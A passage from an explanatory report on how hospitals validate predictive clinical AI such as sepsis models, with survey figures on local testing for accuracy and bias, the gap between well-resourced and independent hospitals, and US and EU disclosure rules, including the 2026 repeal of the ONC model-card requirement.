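The share of alerts that are correct depends on the hospital, but a hospital can estimate its own share if the model's card gives the sensitivity and specificity. At Michigan, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, about 6.6% of stays involved sepsis, and 12% of the stays with an alert were true cases. At a hospital with half that rate of sepsis, only about 6% of alerts would be correct if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A hospital needs both numbers to make this estimate, but among the FDA devices that Lin and colleagues reviewed, fewer than a quarter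 of the summaries gave either one.

However, sensitivity and specificity might change, because the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Designers who had tested it at only one or two hospitals could not have reported this pattern on a card.

A specific warning can be more useful than an overall score. Epic considers the second version of the model unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. A hospital whose laboratory takes 90 minutes to return a blood count can tell that this warning applies to it, whatever its patients are like. Even a full card doesn't reveal some other limits. The second version needed very different alert thresholds at the four health systems that tested it, so a fifth would have to test the model to find its own threshold, even if a card listed the other four.

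### How many hospitals say they test their models

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published an analysis in *Health Affairs* of a 2023 national survey by the American Hospital Association, which 2,425 acute-care hospitals had answered. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of the 1,696 hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Bielick and colleagues mistakenly apply the last two percentages to all 2,425 hospitals.

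The wording of the survey question affects what the figures mean. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) print the question in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government report on the same survey. The question asks what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with answers from "all" to "none". Accuracy means measures such as sensitivity or specificity, and bias means, for example, a difference in false-positive rates between patients of different races.

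Chang and colleagues report separate shares for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models and those that had tested only some or a few.

| | All or most models | Some or a few models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, so they are probably based on that stricter definition. If so, 39% of hospitals using models had not tested most of them for accuracy, or did not know whether they had. Some of those hospitals may have tested at least one model.

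In 2024, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" when asked about testing models for accuracy, and 21% did when asked about bias. If Chang's totals include these answers, as the figures suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no model for accuracy. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the doctors who use them probably don't know either.

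A "yes" is also weak evidence that a hospital knows its own operating bounds. The answer doesn't show how many patients were in the test, when it took place or what the hospital did about a poor result. Data from the "health system" also counts, and a health system may own dozens of hospitals, so a rural hospital could truthfully answer yes because its parent company had tested the model in a city. MedTech Dive notes that hospitals in the 2023 study may also have overstated their testing because AI bias was attracting so much attention.

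### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

Nong's team found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system or had built models themselves. Hospitals that can build a model usually have the staff to test one. Nong explains in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may suit a population very different from their own patients.

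Chang's figures for 2024 show how large the gap is. The first column covers all hospitals. The other three cover only hospitals that use predictive models and show how many of them had tested all or most of their models.

| | Use predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access hospitals | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
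| Other hospitals | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Critical access hospitals are small and remote, with about 25 beds or fewer. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of these hospitals testing AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in hospital systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. The fall is small enough to be chance, since only about half of hospitals answered the survey in 2024, but there is no sign that independent hospitals are catching up.

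Poorer hospitals are also less likely to use models, which limits the number of patients exposed. Independent hospitals that use predictive AI are much less likely than system members to have tested most of it for accuracy. But fewer independent hospitals use it, so hospitals that haven't tested most of their predictive AI make up a similar share of both groups, about 22% of independent hospitals (59% of the 37% that use it) and 21% of system members (24% of the 86% that use it).

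Nong's team suggests that hospitals may skip testing partly because it costs too much, they lack the technical skill or a financial incentive, they underestimate the possible harm, or they believe nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The hospitals did not give these reasons themselves.

Use of generative AI, which includes programs that write clinical notes, has grown quickly, but the questions about local testing in the 2023 and 2024 surveys covered only predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine,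 2025) examined hospitals that used predictive models but had not tested or monitored most of them in any of the three ways. In 2024, 28% of these hospitals were already using generative AI in their record systems.

Even a well-organised hospital may choose to rely on the FDA. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the policy of UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that tests predictive models on its own data. Its committee does not necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the AI and its performance is "well-characterized". The policy gives the example of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Relying on the FDA saves effort, but it works only if the hospital can find out where the device was tested, and fewer than one in five FDA summaries give even the number of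 sites. Google's retinal system had good test results in Thai patients but still had problems in clinics without a dark room.

### The rules in December 2026

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | What it gives users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US device labelling | Intended use, directions and warnings | In force |
| FDA change plans | Updates retested against criteria set in advance | Available to companies; the guidance is non-binding |
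| US model cards for record software | Intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of training and test data | In force until 28 December 2026, then repealed |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Instructions for use, declared accuracy, monitoring after sale | Not yet in force for medical devices |

A change plan lets a company get the FDA's agreement to future updates when it first submits a device. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) describes what the plan contains: the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and the results an update must reach. A change in the incoming data can trigger retraining. If the new version does not reach the required results, the company should not release it. The plan must stay within the authorised use, so a company that wants to add a new patient population may need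 a new submission.

Such a plan can help with shifts that a company foresees and can detect, but companies don't have to submit one. In January 2025 the FDA also published broader draft guidance on AI devices, which covers the data and documentation a company should supply. It was still a draft that September. The Digital Medicine Society points out that the FDA's evaluation is still tied to authorisation, which usually comes before widespread use.

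ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, proposed removing the rule on model cards in December 2025 and published the final repeal in late October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the repeal also ends companies' duty under the certification programme to manage the risks of their predictive models. Companies may still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination laws and, for some products, FDA rules.

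Before the repeal, the rule applied to predictive tools that a company supplied as part of certified record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It did not require a card for models that hospitals built themselves, and about half of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had at least one such model.

The EU's AI Act goes further in its written requirements. Kelly lists the main ones for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Designers must use data that are representative enough for the intended purpose, declare the system's accuracy, and give users instructions for interpreting its output. They must also collect data on performance after sale. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed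 a further delay.

Current disclosures by European companies are also harder to check. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices, so researchers can't simply repeat the American reviews there.

### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of model cards argue that buyers need basic facts about a product they can't inspect. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter opposing the repeal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members would use the cards, also asked ONC to keep the requirement.

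ONC's two main reasons for the repeal were the burden on companies and, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful. Nobody has shown that model cards improve care. But companies had been providing them for only a year when ONC proposed the repeal, which is little time to measure an effect on patients, so the lack of evidence is as much a reason to study the cards as to abolish them.

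The cost of the cards is also hard to judge. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the government expects savings of more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification requirements and revises seven others. A company writes a card once for all its customers. If it stops writing them, each hospital has to ask for the same facts or do without them. When hundreds of hospitals use one model, as they do with Epic's, a single document is probably cheaper than hundreds of enquiries.

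Companies can also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This is a fair concern about a model's design or full list of inputs. It is much weaker for the facts that define a validated context, such as the test patients' ages, the scanner makes and the years covered, because a competitor could hardly rebuild a model from those.

Busy clinicians may never open a model card, and the hospital surveys did not ask whether they do. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read about test data. Model cards may be most useful to the committees that evaluate these products. In Chang's survey, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 reported that a dedicated committee or task force was responsible for evaluating it. A committee choosing a product has time to read two pages and can look for a warning about, for example, late blood counts.

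Even full disclosure would describe only the settings where a model was validated, so a reader would still not know how it performs elsewhere. A model with an almost empty summary might still work well nearly everywhere, and reviews of documents can't show whether it does because they don't test any models.

Kelly proposes attaching consequences to the documents. The company would commit to its stated figures for the model's performance, calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, overall and for separate groups of patients, rather than only describe past tests. The hospital would check these claims every year and after any update or change in its patients. If the results had worsened materially, the parties would look for the cause, then recalibrate the model, exclude a group of patients or suspend its use. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each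 hospital would have to decide what counts as a breach.

A small hospital would find such a contract hard to enforce, because it has few cases to test and may have no one to analyse them. Bielick and colleagues suggest that companies supply ready-made tools for local testing, and that similar hospitals pool their results. For conditions too rare to test even then, they would consider limiting the AI to common, well-tested cases and leaving the rest to clinicians. They also question whether a hospital that can't evaluate a system safely should use it. Barring such hospitals from using AI would protect patients from unchecked models, but would also deny the benefits of good ones to hospitals already short of staff and money.
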